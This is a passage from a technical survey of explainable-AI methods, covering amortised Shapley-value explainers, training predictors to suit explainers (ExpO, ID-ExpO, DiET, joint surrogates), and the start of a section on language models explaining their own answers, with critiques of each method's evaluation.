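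*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adapts FastSHAP to image models that split a picture into 196 patches and use attention to combine information across them. The adapted version, ViT Shapley, can hide a patch by making the attention layers ignore it instead of painting over it. However, the outputs of ordinary classifiers still began to drift when more than about a quarter of the patches were missing, and only fine-tuning on randomly masked images kept them stable.

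Covert and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance between the explainer's scores and the exact Shapley values,

average distance ≤ √(2H × (L − L*))

where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that the exact values would have, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), or about 5.9 for 196 patches. If training brings the loss close to its minimum, the average error must be small, even though the explainer never sees an exact value. But L* is usually unknown, so the formula doesn't reveal how accurate a particular explainer is. It also limits only the average and allows large errors on a few images.

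ViT Shapley was as accurate as KernelSHAP was after about 120,000 runs. On X-rays of bones and joints, hiding patches in ViT Shapley's order of importance cut the classifier's average probability for "abnormal" to 0.307, compared with 0.537 for the next best method and 0.847 for a random order. ViT Shapley could also explain why a photograph might belong to a class the classifier had rejected, while most older methods gave nearly the same explanation for every class.

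In one test, ViT Shapley did worse than several older methods: when the researchers trained new classifiers on images with the most important patches removed, removing the patches it chose reduced accuracy less. The researchers suspected that the shape and position of the gap revealed the class, since a dog-shaped gap still suggests a dog. When they retrained the classifiers without information about the patches' positions, ViT Shapley's removals again reduced accuracy the most, at least when only a few patches were missing. This supports their explanation, and it means that the choice of patches can leak the answer in a test even when no predictor learned from it in training.

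### Learning from noisy explanations

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) trains an explainer directly on Shapley values estimated from many model runs. The explainer is up to 60 times faster than traditional methods, but preparing its training data takes a lot of computation. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed that rough estimates can work just as well if they are *unbiased*, meaning their errors average out to zero.

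Suppose the true Shapley value of income is 0.30 for four very similar applicants, and quick estimates give 0.45, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.25. A network trained to minimize squared error can't match all four when the inputs look nearly the same, so it settles on their average, which is 0.30. In general, when the estimates are unbiased,

average error against the estimates = average error against the true values + variance of the noise

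where both errors are squared. The last term doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the error against the estimates also reduces the error against the true values. More noise makes training slower, but it doesn't change what the network should learn.

This works only if the network doesn't memorize the noise. Each training image has just one estimate, so the network has to average across similar images. Covert and colleagues guarded against memorization by choosing the version of the network that did best on separate validation images, which also had noisy estimates.

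They tested the method on Imagenette photographs. An explainer trained on estimates from 512 KernelSHAP samples per image was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. For datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, labelling the images with 2,257 samples each and training a network on the results gave a lower error than running KernelSHAP directly with 2,440 samples per image, which took the same total amount of computing. FastSHAP was about as accurate as the trained explainer for the same amount of computing.

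Bias in the estimates matters more than the size of their errors. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators the researchers tried, but its errors don't average out to zero. The explainer trained on its estimates was less accurate than the estimates themselves.

A different problem arose with LIME and with Banzhaf values, a relative of Shapley values that gives every set of features the same weight. These scores are tiny for most images and large for a few. The squared error depends mainly on those few, so a network can reduce it by getting them right and predicting almost zero for the rest. The trained explainers had a lower squared error than the noisy estimates, but they ranked the features within an image less accurately. Rescaling each image's scores to the same overall size improved the rankings but raised the squared error. Shapley values largely avoid this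 problem because they must add up to the full change in the output.

### Training on the faithfulness scores themselves

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains the explainer to do well on ten existing measures of faithfulness, rather than to reproduce Shapley values. The method also appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, under the title *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*.

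Four of the measures hide various sets of features and check whether sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output. For the loan applicant, hiding income and debt (total score 0.45) lowers the output by 0.50, while hiding job tenure and missed payments (total score near zero) lowers it by 0.05. DeepFaith's first loss is the negative of the correlation between total scores and drops, so training increases the correlation. The other six measures hide or restore features in order of importance and track the output.

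Guo and colleagues prove that an explainer with the highest possible correlation for every input and every collection of sets would also be optimal on all ten measures. The proof assumes that such an explainer exists, which is often false. Suppose a review says "dull" twice and "too long" twice, and the classifier needs to see each criticism only once. Hiding both copies of "dull" lowers the output, as does hiding both copies of "too long", but hiding one copy of each changes nothing. The scores would have to satisfy

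dull₁ + dull₂ > dull₁ + long₁

long₁ + long₂ > dull₂ + long₂

The first line requires dull₂ to score higher than long₁, and the second requires the reverse, so no set of scores can satisfy both. The loss is still a reasonable objective, but the theorem guarantees nothing for predictors with this kind of redundancy.

The second loss trains DeepFaith to imitate explanations from existing methods. For one ImageNet classifier, the researchers ran 14 such methods on 20,000 images, removed near-duplicate explanations, scored the rest on all ten measures and discarded any that fell below a threshold on any measure. Training relies mainly on imitation at first, then shifts its emphasis to the correlation loss. Both losses seem necessary. On retina scans, hiding features in order of importance gave an average output (lower is better) of 0.830 with the correlation loss alone, 0.463 with imitation alone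 and 0.356 with both.

The researchers then ranked DeepFaith and the older methods on each of the ten measures, for 12 combinations of dataset and predictor. DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten combinations and tied for best in the other two. Its average ranks ran from 1.8 to 4.4, and a method that was best on every measure would average 1, so older methods still beat it on some measures. The ICLR abstract nevertheless describes the explainer as better than all earlier methods on all the measures.

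Some of the baselines were also weak. LIME and KernelSHAP used only 10 samples per input, whereas KernelSHAP's usual default for 196 patches is 2,440. The comparison didn't include FastSHAP or ViT Shapley, the most relevant methods to compare against.

The larger problem is that the same ten measures were used to select the training examples, motivate the loss and produce the ranking. The results show that DeepFaith learned its training task and could perform it on new inputs, but not that its explanations are more faithful in any other sense. If hiding a patch changes the classifier's prediction because the gap looks strange, all ten measures can rate that patch as important, and DeepFaith learns to highlight it. An independent test needs measures that weren't used in training. FastSHAP is easier to check, since anyone can run a slow method long enough to estimate its target scores on a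 few inputs and compare FastSHAP's scores with them.

### When the explainer is wrong about one input

A low average error does not help a person who receives a bad explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a language model classified as negative. The slow method identified "not amazing" as a reason, but the amortised explainer highlighted "Better than" instead.

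To remedy this, they predict which explanations are likely to be poor and spend more computation on those. They propose two ways to detect poor explanations. The first trains several explainers (20 in their experiments) that differ only in their random seeds, and flags inputs on which the explainers disagree. The second trains another network to predict the size of the explainer's error.

The user decides what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the method runs a sampling estimator and mixes the two results:

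λ × fast explanation + (1 − λ) × sampled explanation

If the fast explanation gives income a score of 0.20, the sampled one gives it 0.40, and the fast one's weight λ is 0.4, the final score is 0.32. The value of λ comes from a separate set of inputs and depends on how uncertain the fast explanation is. Mixing is better than switching to the sampled explanation, because a sampled explanation that uses little compute can be worse than the fast one. In two of the four datasets, switching increased the error while mixing reduced it.

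The detectors found real differences in quality. These are average squared errors against the slow method:

| Task | All inputs | The half judged most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

On the income data, the other half must therefore have an average error of at least 0.025, more than eight times as high. The worst explanations also improved when only 20 percent of inputs received the extra computation.

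The first detector relies on disagreement between explainers, so it misses mistakes they all make. The second learns from errors measured against noisy estimates, so it may flag inputs whose estimates are noisy even when the fast explanation is good. Both may also fail under distribution shift, because they learned what a poor explanation looks like from the original data. Still, detecting poor explanations and redoing them with the slow method is a sensible addition to any amortised explainer whose explanations affect individual people, and it adds little computation when only a small share of inputs needs the slow method.

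### Which model is being explained?

A perfectly accurate FastSHAP explainer would still describe the surrogate. Suppose a loan model outputs 1 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else, and ignores all other features. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and exactly those applicants own their homes. For one of them, the outputs would be:

| Visible features | Surrogate | Loan model with random replacements |
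|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Home ownership | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the surrogate, income and home ownership each have a Shapley value of 0.25. With random replacements, income has a value of 0.5 and home ownership has a value of 0. The surrogate has correctly learned that homeowners get a 1, but the loan model does not use home ownership. The surrogate's values are observational Shapley values, the same kind that gave credit to body mass index in the health survey. *FastSHAP* describes them as showing the model's dependence on information instead of its algebraic dependence on each feature.

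The surrogate may also copy the predictor imperfectly. FastSHAP's scores add up to the change in the surrogate's output, which may differ from the predictor's even when every feature is visible. The accuracy tests that use a surrogate don't measure this gap, because their "correct" Shapley values also come from the surrogate. The two models are easy to compare on complete inputs, but checking the surrogate on incomplete inputs is much harder, since the true averages are seldom known.

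FastSHAP doesn't need a surrogate, though. On the marketing data, it was just as efficient with random or fixed replacements, so a user can choose the definition that suits the question and still get fast explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortisation to compare such definitions under identical conditions, so that sampling noise doesn't obscure their differences.

Another option is to train the predictor itself on randomly masked inputs. It can then handle masked inputs without a surrogate, and the explanations describe the model that makes the decisions. Covert, Kim and Lee repeated their main tests with such a classifier and got similar results. But this option requires control over the predictor's training and may change its predictions.

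## Training the predictor to suit an explanation method without changing its answers

An explainer trained for a fixed predictor has to describe the predictor as it is. If the predictor's output bends sharply between similar inputs, no short explanation will describe it well. The alternative is to keep a standard explainer such as LIME and change the predictor until the explainer can describe it well. But those bends may help make the predictor accurate, so these methods also need a way to preserve its answers.

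### ExpO: a penalty for what a linear formula misses

ExpO adds one term to the predictor's usual training loss:

prediction loss + γ × explanation error

The weight γ sets how much the explanation error counts in training. To compute this error, ExpO samples neighbours of each training input by adding random noise to its features. It then uses least squares to fit a linear formula to the predictor's outputs at those neighbours, and averages the squared differences between the formula's outputs and the predictor's.

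The least-squares fit has an exact solution that changes smoothly with the predictor's outputs, so backpropagation can run through the fit to the predictor's weights. ExpO then discards the formula, which it uses only to measure how far the predictor is from linear around that input.

ExpO needs more neighbours than features, because otherwise a linear formula can match every output exactly and the error is zero however nonlinear the predictor is. This makes the method slow on data with many features, as the computation needed for the fit grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore also tried a version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It ran about twice as fast per step on a dataset with 90 features, but its gains were smaller on average.

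### What the predictor gives up

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the correct answer for an input x is x + x² and the predictor has the form x + cx², where training sets c. Both losses are mean squared errors at x = −1, 0 and 1.

At these points the predictor outputs −1 + c, 0 and 1 + c. ExpO's linear formula has no constant term, so the explanation is a line through zero. The best such line is x, whatever the value of c, and it misses the three outputs by c, 0 and c. The explanation error is therefore 2c²/3. The predictor itself misses the correct answer by 1 − c at both ends, so the prediction error is 2(1 − c)²/3. The total is

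(2/3) × [(1 − c)² + γc²]

which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + γ).

| γ | Best c | Explanation error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.54 |

A weak penalty of γ = 0.1 lowers the explanation error by 0.12 but raises the prediction error by only 0.006, because the prediction loss is almost flat near its minimum. At γ = 1 the two errors are equal, and at higher values the predictor loses most of its curvature.

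The explanation is the same line in every row. It becomes more faithful because training changes the predictor, removing the part that the line left out.

### ExpO on real data

Real networks can usually fit the same data in many ways, some easier to explain than others, so they may lose less accuracy than the network in the example. Plumb and colleagues also used weak penalties. They tried six weights, from a thousandth to a tenth of the main loss's weight, and kept the one that predicted best on validation data. This helps explain why accuracy held steady while the error of LIME's explanations fell by at least 25 percent on test data. On a wine-quality dataset, the error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025.

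The gains carried over to MAPLE, the explainer that learns its own neighbourhoods, but some were smaller. MAPLE's error around each input fell by at least 22 percent on all seven datasets measured. The earlier workshop version also bounds how much worse the linear fit can be on new inputs than on training inputs, provided both come from the same source. The bound depends on how much the predictor's output varies within each neighbourhood.

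Common penalties on the size of a network's weights had almost no effect on LIME or MAPLE, so the gains don't come from simplifying the network in a general way. Other kinds of simplification may still help. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI for vehicles, reports that deleting many of a network's weights made simple gradient-based explanations score higher on faithfulness, but in one of its comparisons the pruned networks scored about the same as ordinary ones.

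Plumb and colleagues also tested whether the explanations had become more useful. They asked 60 people recruited online to raise a model's predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time. After each change, they saw a new explanation of how much each feature should move the price. The features had no names, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. Each person did the task with an ordinary model and an ExpO model side by side.

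After the researchers excluded six people who seemed to be clicking at random, the remaining 54 averaged 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of the 54, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference. A simple program that used only the explanations also needed fewer steps with the ExpO model.

This is better evidence than most user studies, because the task depends on whether the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do. But it doesn't show that people understood the ordinary model any better, since the ExpO model was a different one that was easier to steer.

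For images, where a change to a single pixel means little, ExpO has a second version that penalizes any change in the model's output near each input, so that similar images get similar explanations. On handwritten digits, the measured instability of gradient-based explanations fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy was 99 percent with and without the penalty. However, a stable explanation can still be wrong. Shrinking all the gradients also lowers this measure, even if their pattern stays erratic.

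### Training on insertion and deletion scores

A good linear fit doesn't guarantee good scores on tests that hide features. *Explanation-Based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-Aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) presents ID-ExpO, which trains the predictor directly on two such scores. *Insertion* starts with a blank image, restores the pixels in order of importance and averages the predictor's probability for the label along the way. *Deletion* starts with the full image and removes the pixels in the same order. A faithful explanation should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

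Neither score gives a usable gradient, because both depend on the ranking of the pixels, which changes only in sudden swaps. ID-ExpO replaces the sharp cut-off between kept and removed features with a gradual one. Each feature keeps a share r of its real value and takes the rest from an average value, where

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−T × (score − t)))

The threshold t lies halfway between the lowest score above the cut-off and the highest score below it. The steepness T is one divided by the average gap between different scores.

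If the loan applicant's scores are 0.30 for income, 0.15 for debt and zero for job tenure and missed payments, and we keep the top two features, then t is 0.075 and T is about 6.7. Income keeps 82 percent of its real value, debt keeps 62 percent, and the other two keep 38 percent each. A sharp cut-off would keep all of income and debt and none of the other two. With so few features, the soft version only roughly approximates the real score, but the share each feature keeps changes smoothly with the scores.

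ID-ExpO fine-tunes a trained predictor. Besides the usual prediction loss, it penalizes low probabilities for the correct label when only the features the explanation marks as important are visible, and high ones when those features are hidden. It recomputes the explanation at every step with LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from an image network's internal activations and gradients. LIME needs 200 masked copies of each image, so one update on 128 images takes 25,600 runs of the predictor.

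Yoshikawa and Iwata compared the insertion and deletion scores of 1,000 test photographs before and after fine-tuning, with Grad-CAM as the explainer:

| Fine-tuning method | Both scores better | Both scores worse |
|---|---|---|
| ID-ExpO | 57.8% | 6.9% |
| ExpO, stability version | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| ExpO, linear-fit version | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Prediction loss only | 34.6% | 11.1% |

For about a third of the photographs, ID-ExpO improved one score but not the other. Without the explanation penalty, more than a third still improved on both scores, so a gain in these scores isn't necessarily due to the penalty.

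ID-ExpO also did better on a measure it hadn't trained on, which removes 300 pixels at random and checks whether the drop in confidence matches their total importance. Yoshikawa and Iwata conclude that the method doesn't overfit the insertion and deletion measures. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the extra measure also removes pixels, and a predictor that has learned to respond predictably to removed pixels could do well on all three.

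The ID-ExpO loss also permits encoding. During training, ID-ExpO computes each explanation for the correct label, uses it to mask the image, and rewards the predictor for predicting that label. The predictor could therefore learn to infer the label partly from the shape of the mask, as in joint training with a selector. A separately trained network such as EVAL-X could show whether this happens.

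### Training a linear stand-in alongside the predictor

LIME fits a new formula for every input. Some users want one simple model, called a *surrogate*, that describes the predictor everywhere. This differs from FastSHAP's surrogate, which is a second complex network for handling gaps in the input. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos, in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, train a neural network f and a linear surrogate g at the same time, to minimize

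α × prediction loss of f + (1 − α) × (f(x) − g(x))²

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Because f also learns from the second term, it moves towards something a linear model can imitate. On Californian house prices, the errors were:

| Training | Network's prediction error | Gap between network and surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.237 | 0.199 |
| Joint, α = 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.152 |
| Joint, α = 0.8 | 0.221 | 0.100 |
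| Joint, α = 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.025 |
| Joint, α = 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.0006 |

At α = 0.1, the surrogate describes the network almost perfectly. But an ordinary linear model has a prediction error of 0.410 on this data, so the network predicts barely better than a linear model and there is little reason to use it. At α = 0.8 and 0.9, both columns are better than with separate training, so the linear model seems to have kept the network from overfitting.

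A predictor that is easier to describe as a whole isn't always easier to describe locally. Joint training reduced LIME's error at every α on house prices, but increased it at four of the nine settings on Titanic passengers. These results come from a single run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Keeping the predictions accurate

The simplest safeguard is to choose the weight of the explanation term carefully. Plumb and colleagues chose it by prediction loss alone. Yoshikawa and Iwata chose their settings by a validation score that sums insertion, one minus deletion, and twice the accuracy. This score discourages losses in accuracy but doesn't limit them, since a two-point gain in insertion offsets a one-point loss in accuracy. Counting accuracy three times instead of twice kept it close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the insertion and deletion scores covered half of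 each image. When they covered only 30 percent of the pixels, accuracy on photographs fell even with the higher weight, because the training pushed the predictor to rely on less of the image than it needed. Training with KernelSHAP also reduced accuracy on some tabular datasets.

A stricter rule is to set an accuracy limit first and then take the strongest explanation penalty that respects it. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos suggest constrained training as future work, but with the limit on the explanation error. Their results show what a limit on accuracy might achieve. If the joint network must predict at least as well as the separately trained one, the strongest penalties that qualify are:

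| Dataset | α | Gap, separate training | Gap, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Income | 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| House prices | 0.8 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Fuel economy | 0.8 | 0.093 | 0.055 |

No setting qualifies on the Titanic data, though α = 0.4 comes within half a percentage point of the accuracy limit and cuts the gap from 0.048 to 0.011. The improvements in the table range from 41 to 59 percent, far below the 97 percent or more that the strongest penalty achieves, but they involve no loss of accuracy. They are somewhat optimistic because α was chosen using test results. In practice, α should be chosen on validation data and the result checked on separate data.

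### Balancing the two goals at every step

In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) recalculate α at every training step instead of keeping it fixed. They look for a change to the predictor's weights that improves both the prediction and the surrogate's fit.

For example, suppose a predictor has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 0) for the prediction loss and (−1, 1) for the gap. Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. The plain average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the prediction loss but leaves the gap almost unchanged. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a weighted average of (0.2, 0.6), and a small step against that lowers both. The method chooses the weights that make the weighted average as short as possible.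 If its length is zero, no small step can lower both losses, and training stops.

This rule compares each step only with the one before, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished predictor will be as good as one trained for accuracy alone. On the MAGIC classification dataset, the network's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.82, halfway to the 0.78 of a plain linear model. This is a larger loss than the abstract's "less than 3%" suggests.

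The gap on MAGIC was only 0.00003, which corresponds to a typical difference of about half a percentage point between the outputs of the network and its linear surrogate. Unless many outputs lie very near the cut-off between the classes, a surrogate this close to the network must classify almost as well, and the user could deploy it instead. The exact figure is doubtful, however, because the reported spread between runs is more than 30 times the average.

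Charalampakos and colleagues also trained both models at the same time but gave each only its own loss. On three of four datasets, the gap was no smaller than with separate training. Training at the same time therefore isn't enough to narrow the gap, and the predictor has to change.

In the other experiment, they copied a finished predictor and trained the copy with the surrogate, adding a penalty for any difference between the copy's outputs and the original's. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. On house prices, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.08, while with their main method it was 0.014. The reported prediction errors for the copy and the original match to the last digit on all four datasets, including the spread between runs, so the table may just repeat the original's figures.

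### Predicting and explaining with different final layers

Predictions are also safer if the simple model that explains them doesn't have to make them. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, use this idea for explanations that consist of past cases. Their explanation model gives each class the score

Σ (influence of training example n) × (similarity of the input to example n)

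For a loan applicant, one earlier customer who repaid might have an influence of 1.5 and a similarity of 2, and another who defaulted might have an influence of −1 and a similarity of 0.5. The score for repayment is then 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the explanation is these two customers. A bank's data may contain thousands of customers with some influence, which would be useless as an explanation, so the loss has three parts:

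prediction error + λ × disagreement between the two models + η × number of examples used

The predictor and the explanation model share one network, which turns the input into numerical features. They differ only in the last step, where the predictor has an ordinary final layer and the explanation model compares the input with the chosen examples. A change to the shared network that helps the explanation therefore also changes the features the predictor uses. Raising λ generally made the two models agree more often and the predictor less accurate.

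Iwata and Yoshikawa compared this design with two alternatives on four small datasets. If the explanation model makes the predictions itself, the explanation always matches them, but accuracy is poor with only a few examples. If the predictor is trained first, accuracy is good, but a few examples can't reproduce its answers well. Their jointly trained predictor was almost as accurate as the one trained first, and it agreed with its explanation model much more often. On photographs in ten classes, the penalty on the number of examples led to one typical image per class, while training without it picked several images from some classes and none from others.

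With two separate outputs, a user can also check each explanation without knowing the correct answer. If the predictor and the explanation model output different classes, the explanation is wrong about that input and shouldn't be shown. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the predictor may have reached the same class in a different way.

### DiET: adjusting a finished predictor

DiET is the most systematic attempt to preserve the original answers. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, designed it for image classifiers whose answers can change just because hiding pixels makes an image look strange. In their example, a model distinguishes cows from camels. If painting over the sky changes the model's answer for this reason alone, an explainer that hides pixels will wrongly mark the sky as important.

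They call the part of an image that carries information about the label the *signal*, and the rest the *distractor*. The remedy is to make the model insensitive to the removal of distractors. But nobody knows in advance which pixels are distractors, and finding them requires a model that is already insensitive to their removal. DiET gets around this by improving the masks and the model in turn:

1. Copy the original model, and give every training image a mask that keeps all its pixels.
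2. Hold the copy fixed and shrink each image's mask, as long as the copy's output on the masked image stays close to its output on the full image.
3. Round the mask values to 0 or 1, keeping a smaller share of the pixels than in the previous round.
4. Hold the masks fixed and train the copy.
5. Return to step 2, until the masks are as small as planned.

In step 4, the copy learns to minimize

|copy on full image − copy on masked image| + λ × |original on full image − copy on full image|

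Bhalla and colleagues call the first term data distillation and the second model distillation, and weight them equally. Suppose the original loan model gives a 0.90 probability of repayment, and the copy gives 0.88 from all the features and 0.80 from income and debt alone. Counting only this probability, the first term is 0.08 (0.88 − 0.80) and the second is 0.02 (0.90 − 0.88).

Each term prevents a failure that the other allows. With data distillation alone, the copy could give every applicant the same probability, which no mask would change. Model distillation alone would let the copy stay identical to the original, and so just as sensitive to hidden features. Neither term uses the true labels, so DiET can work with unlabelled images. In one test with 95 percent of each image hidden, it reached 93.7 percent accuracy using only 1,500 unlabelled images, compared with 96.6 percent after tuning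 on the full training set.

REAL-X's predictor must work with random masks, most of which are useless as explanations, whereas DiET's model only needs to work with the masks that training is converging on. Bhalla and colleagues hid everything but the known signal and measured how much the output changed. On handwritten digits, the change was 0.027 for DiET's model, 0.107 for the original model and 0.167 for a model trained on random masks.

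### How well DiET preserves answers and finds the signal

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on three sets of images. Each image in the first set shows a handwritten digit on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractors. The second set consists of chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. They added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy X-ray, and the original model learned to rely on it completely. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the model's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero. The third set consists of photographs of faces, and the task is to name the hair colour.

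They measured how often the adjusted model chose the same class as the original, and how much the pixels it marked overlapped with the known signal. The overlap score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on full images | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Adjusted model on masked images, original on full ones | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.975 |
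| Overlap with known signal, DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | unknown signal |
| Overlap, best gradient-based method | 0.389 | 0.528 | unknown signal |

The overlap measure is strict. For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.461 means that about 63 percent of the marked pixels belong to the digit, and 0.821 means about 90 percent. A network designed to be interpretable from the start did as well as DiET on the digits, with 0.465, but the researchers couldn't train it successfully on the X-rays.

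A high overlap score is stronger evidence on the X-rays than on the digits. Moving the patches on the X-rays established what the original model used, so a high overlap there shows that the explanation is right about the model. On the digits, the known signal is the whole digit, but a classifier may need only part of it, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A faithful explanation would then have a low overlap. Bhalla and colleagues prove that their masks recover the signal, but only for an ideal predictor that uses all the available evidence, on data with no redundant evidence.

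On the face images, the adjusted model was still right 96 percent of the time with the least important 80 percent of pixels hidden. Its accuracy fell to 34 percent with the most important 80 percent hidden, roughly what guessing would give for three equally common hair colours.

### Does the adjusted model reason like the original?

DiET hardly changed the model's answers to ordinary images, with agreement of 99.5 percent or more, but it may still have changed the reasons for those answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from agreement on every possible input. Two models are equivalent only if they agree on every possible input, and tests on a dataset can establish agreement only on the points tested.

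In the loan data where high income and home ownership always occur together, one model might approve everyone with a high income and another everyone who owns a home. Both give the same answer for every applicant in the data, so either would satisfy the model distillation objective, but they would give different answers for a high earner who rents.

Bhalla and colleagues' own tests show that the adjusted and original models behave differently on unfamiliar images. With random noise added to the pixels, they were right on the following percentages of images:

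| Images | Noise level | Adjusted | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.2 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 61.0 | 17.6 |
| Faces | 0.4 | 67.5 | 53.7 |
| Faces | 1.0 | 33.5 | 43.8 |

The adjusted model is usually more robust than the original, which is welcome but means the two behave differently. Some difference is unavoidable because DiET is designed to change how the model responds to altered images. Most explainers test a model on altered images, so the two models can get different explanations even where they give identical answers on normal images.

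In one example, training with ExpO changed how much a model relied on different features. Plumb and colleagues compared an ordinary model of house prices with an ExpO model of similar accuracy. In LIME's explanations for one house, the coefficient for the share of poorer residents in the area was −0.24 for the ordinary model and −0.47 for the ExpO model. The coefficient for distance from centres of employment was −0.29 for the ordinary model and −0.16 for the ExpO model. LIME's formula fitted both models equally well, with an error of 0.0033, so a poor explanation of the ordinary model can't account for these differences.

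Some of the evidence for DiET does bear on the original model. The original relied on the patch that DiET found on the X-rays. Bhalla and colleagues also tried DiET's masks on the original models, and hiding the pixels that DiET ranked lowest generally did less damage than hiding those that gradient-based methods ranked lowest. This check is worth repeating whenever someone uses an adjusted model to explain the original. Testing on inputs that break the usual correlations, such as high earners who rent, is even more informative.

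How much this matters depends on which model makes the decisions. If the bank replaces its old loan model with the adjusted one, the new model can reason differently as long as it's accurate and well explained. But if the old model stays in use, or an applicant wants to know why it rejected her last year, an explanation can be clear and faithful to the adjusted model without showing how the old one reached its decision.

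Anyone who publishes such explanations should therefore state which model the explanations describe. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that users of simple stand-in models report how they defined the neighbourhood of an input, what share of test cases the stand-in fits acceptably, and where it is unreliable. A report on an adjusted predictor should include the cases where its answer differs from the original's. Even at 99.5 percent agreement, a bank with 100,000 applicants would have about 500 such cases.

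## Training language models to explain their own answers

A language model often serves as both the predictor and the explainer, giving an answer and then writing a reason for it when asked. The same weights produce both, so training the explanations can also change the answers. By contrast, when a bank adjusts its loan model to suit LIME, LIME itself stays the same, and the bank can compare the new model's answers with the old one's.

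Free text is also harder to score than a mask. A selector picks features from a fixed list, so a researcher can hide them and measure how much the prediction changes. A language model might write that it rejected an applicant because of "her overall risk profile", which doesn't identify a specific feature to hide.

There is also no single correct explanation to train on, because models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose two language models reject the same applicant, one because of her debt and the other because of her missed payments. Neither model's explanation would be true of the other. If further training makes the first model rely on missed payments instead, its old explanation becomes false.

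### Predicting answers to related questions

Language models can explain their answers to some extent without special training, as Mayne and colleagues found in their test of how well observers predict a model's answers. Each observer is itself a language model. It sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

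(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations removed.

The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. The related question describes another patient who differs in one or two features. Both descriptions usually come from real records, which avoids the implausible inputs that random edits can create. Over 7,000 pairs of questions and five observers, the models' scores of 11 to 37 percent correspond to a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 points in plain accuracy.

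Average scores by subject ranged from 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. A perfect score isn't possible, because a model sometimes answers the same question differently on another try. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would score 77.8 percent. The actual score was 35.6 percent, so randomness explains only about a third of the shortfall.

The share of explanations that led all five observers to the wrong prediction ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. On the income data, such explanations were more common when the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant information, and were not hiding social bias.

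Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The drop appeared in all five families, so it is probably real, but it is small. The replacement explanations kept 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so most of it came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

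Hong and Roth ran a similar comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), using both people and language models as observers, and also got positive results. Explanations are therefore somewhat useful even before models are trained to give them, but they could be much better.

### Supervised training on the most influential word

One way to get training examples is to measure what a model relies on and write that down as its explanation. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with erasure. They gave a model a text such as "I hate waking up early", recorded its answer ("negative"), and computed for each word

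influence = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with the word redacted)

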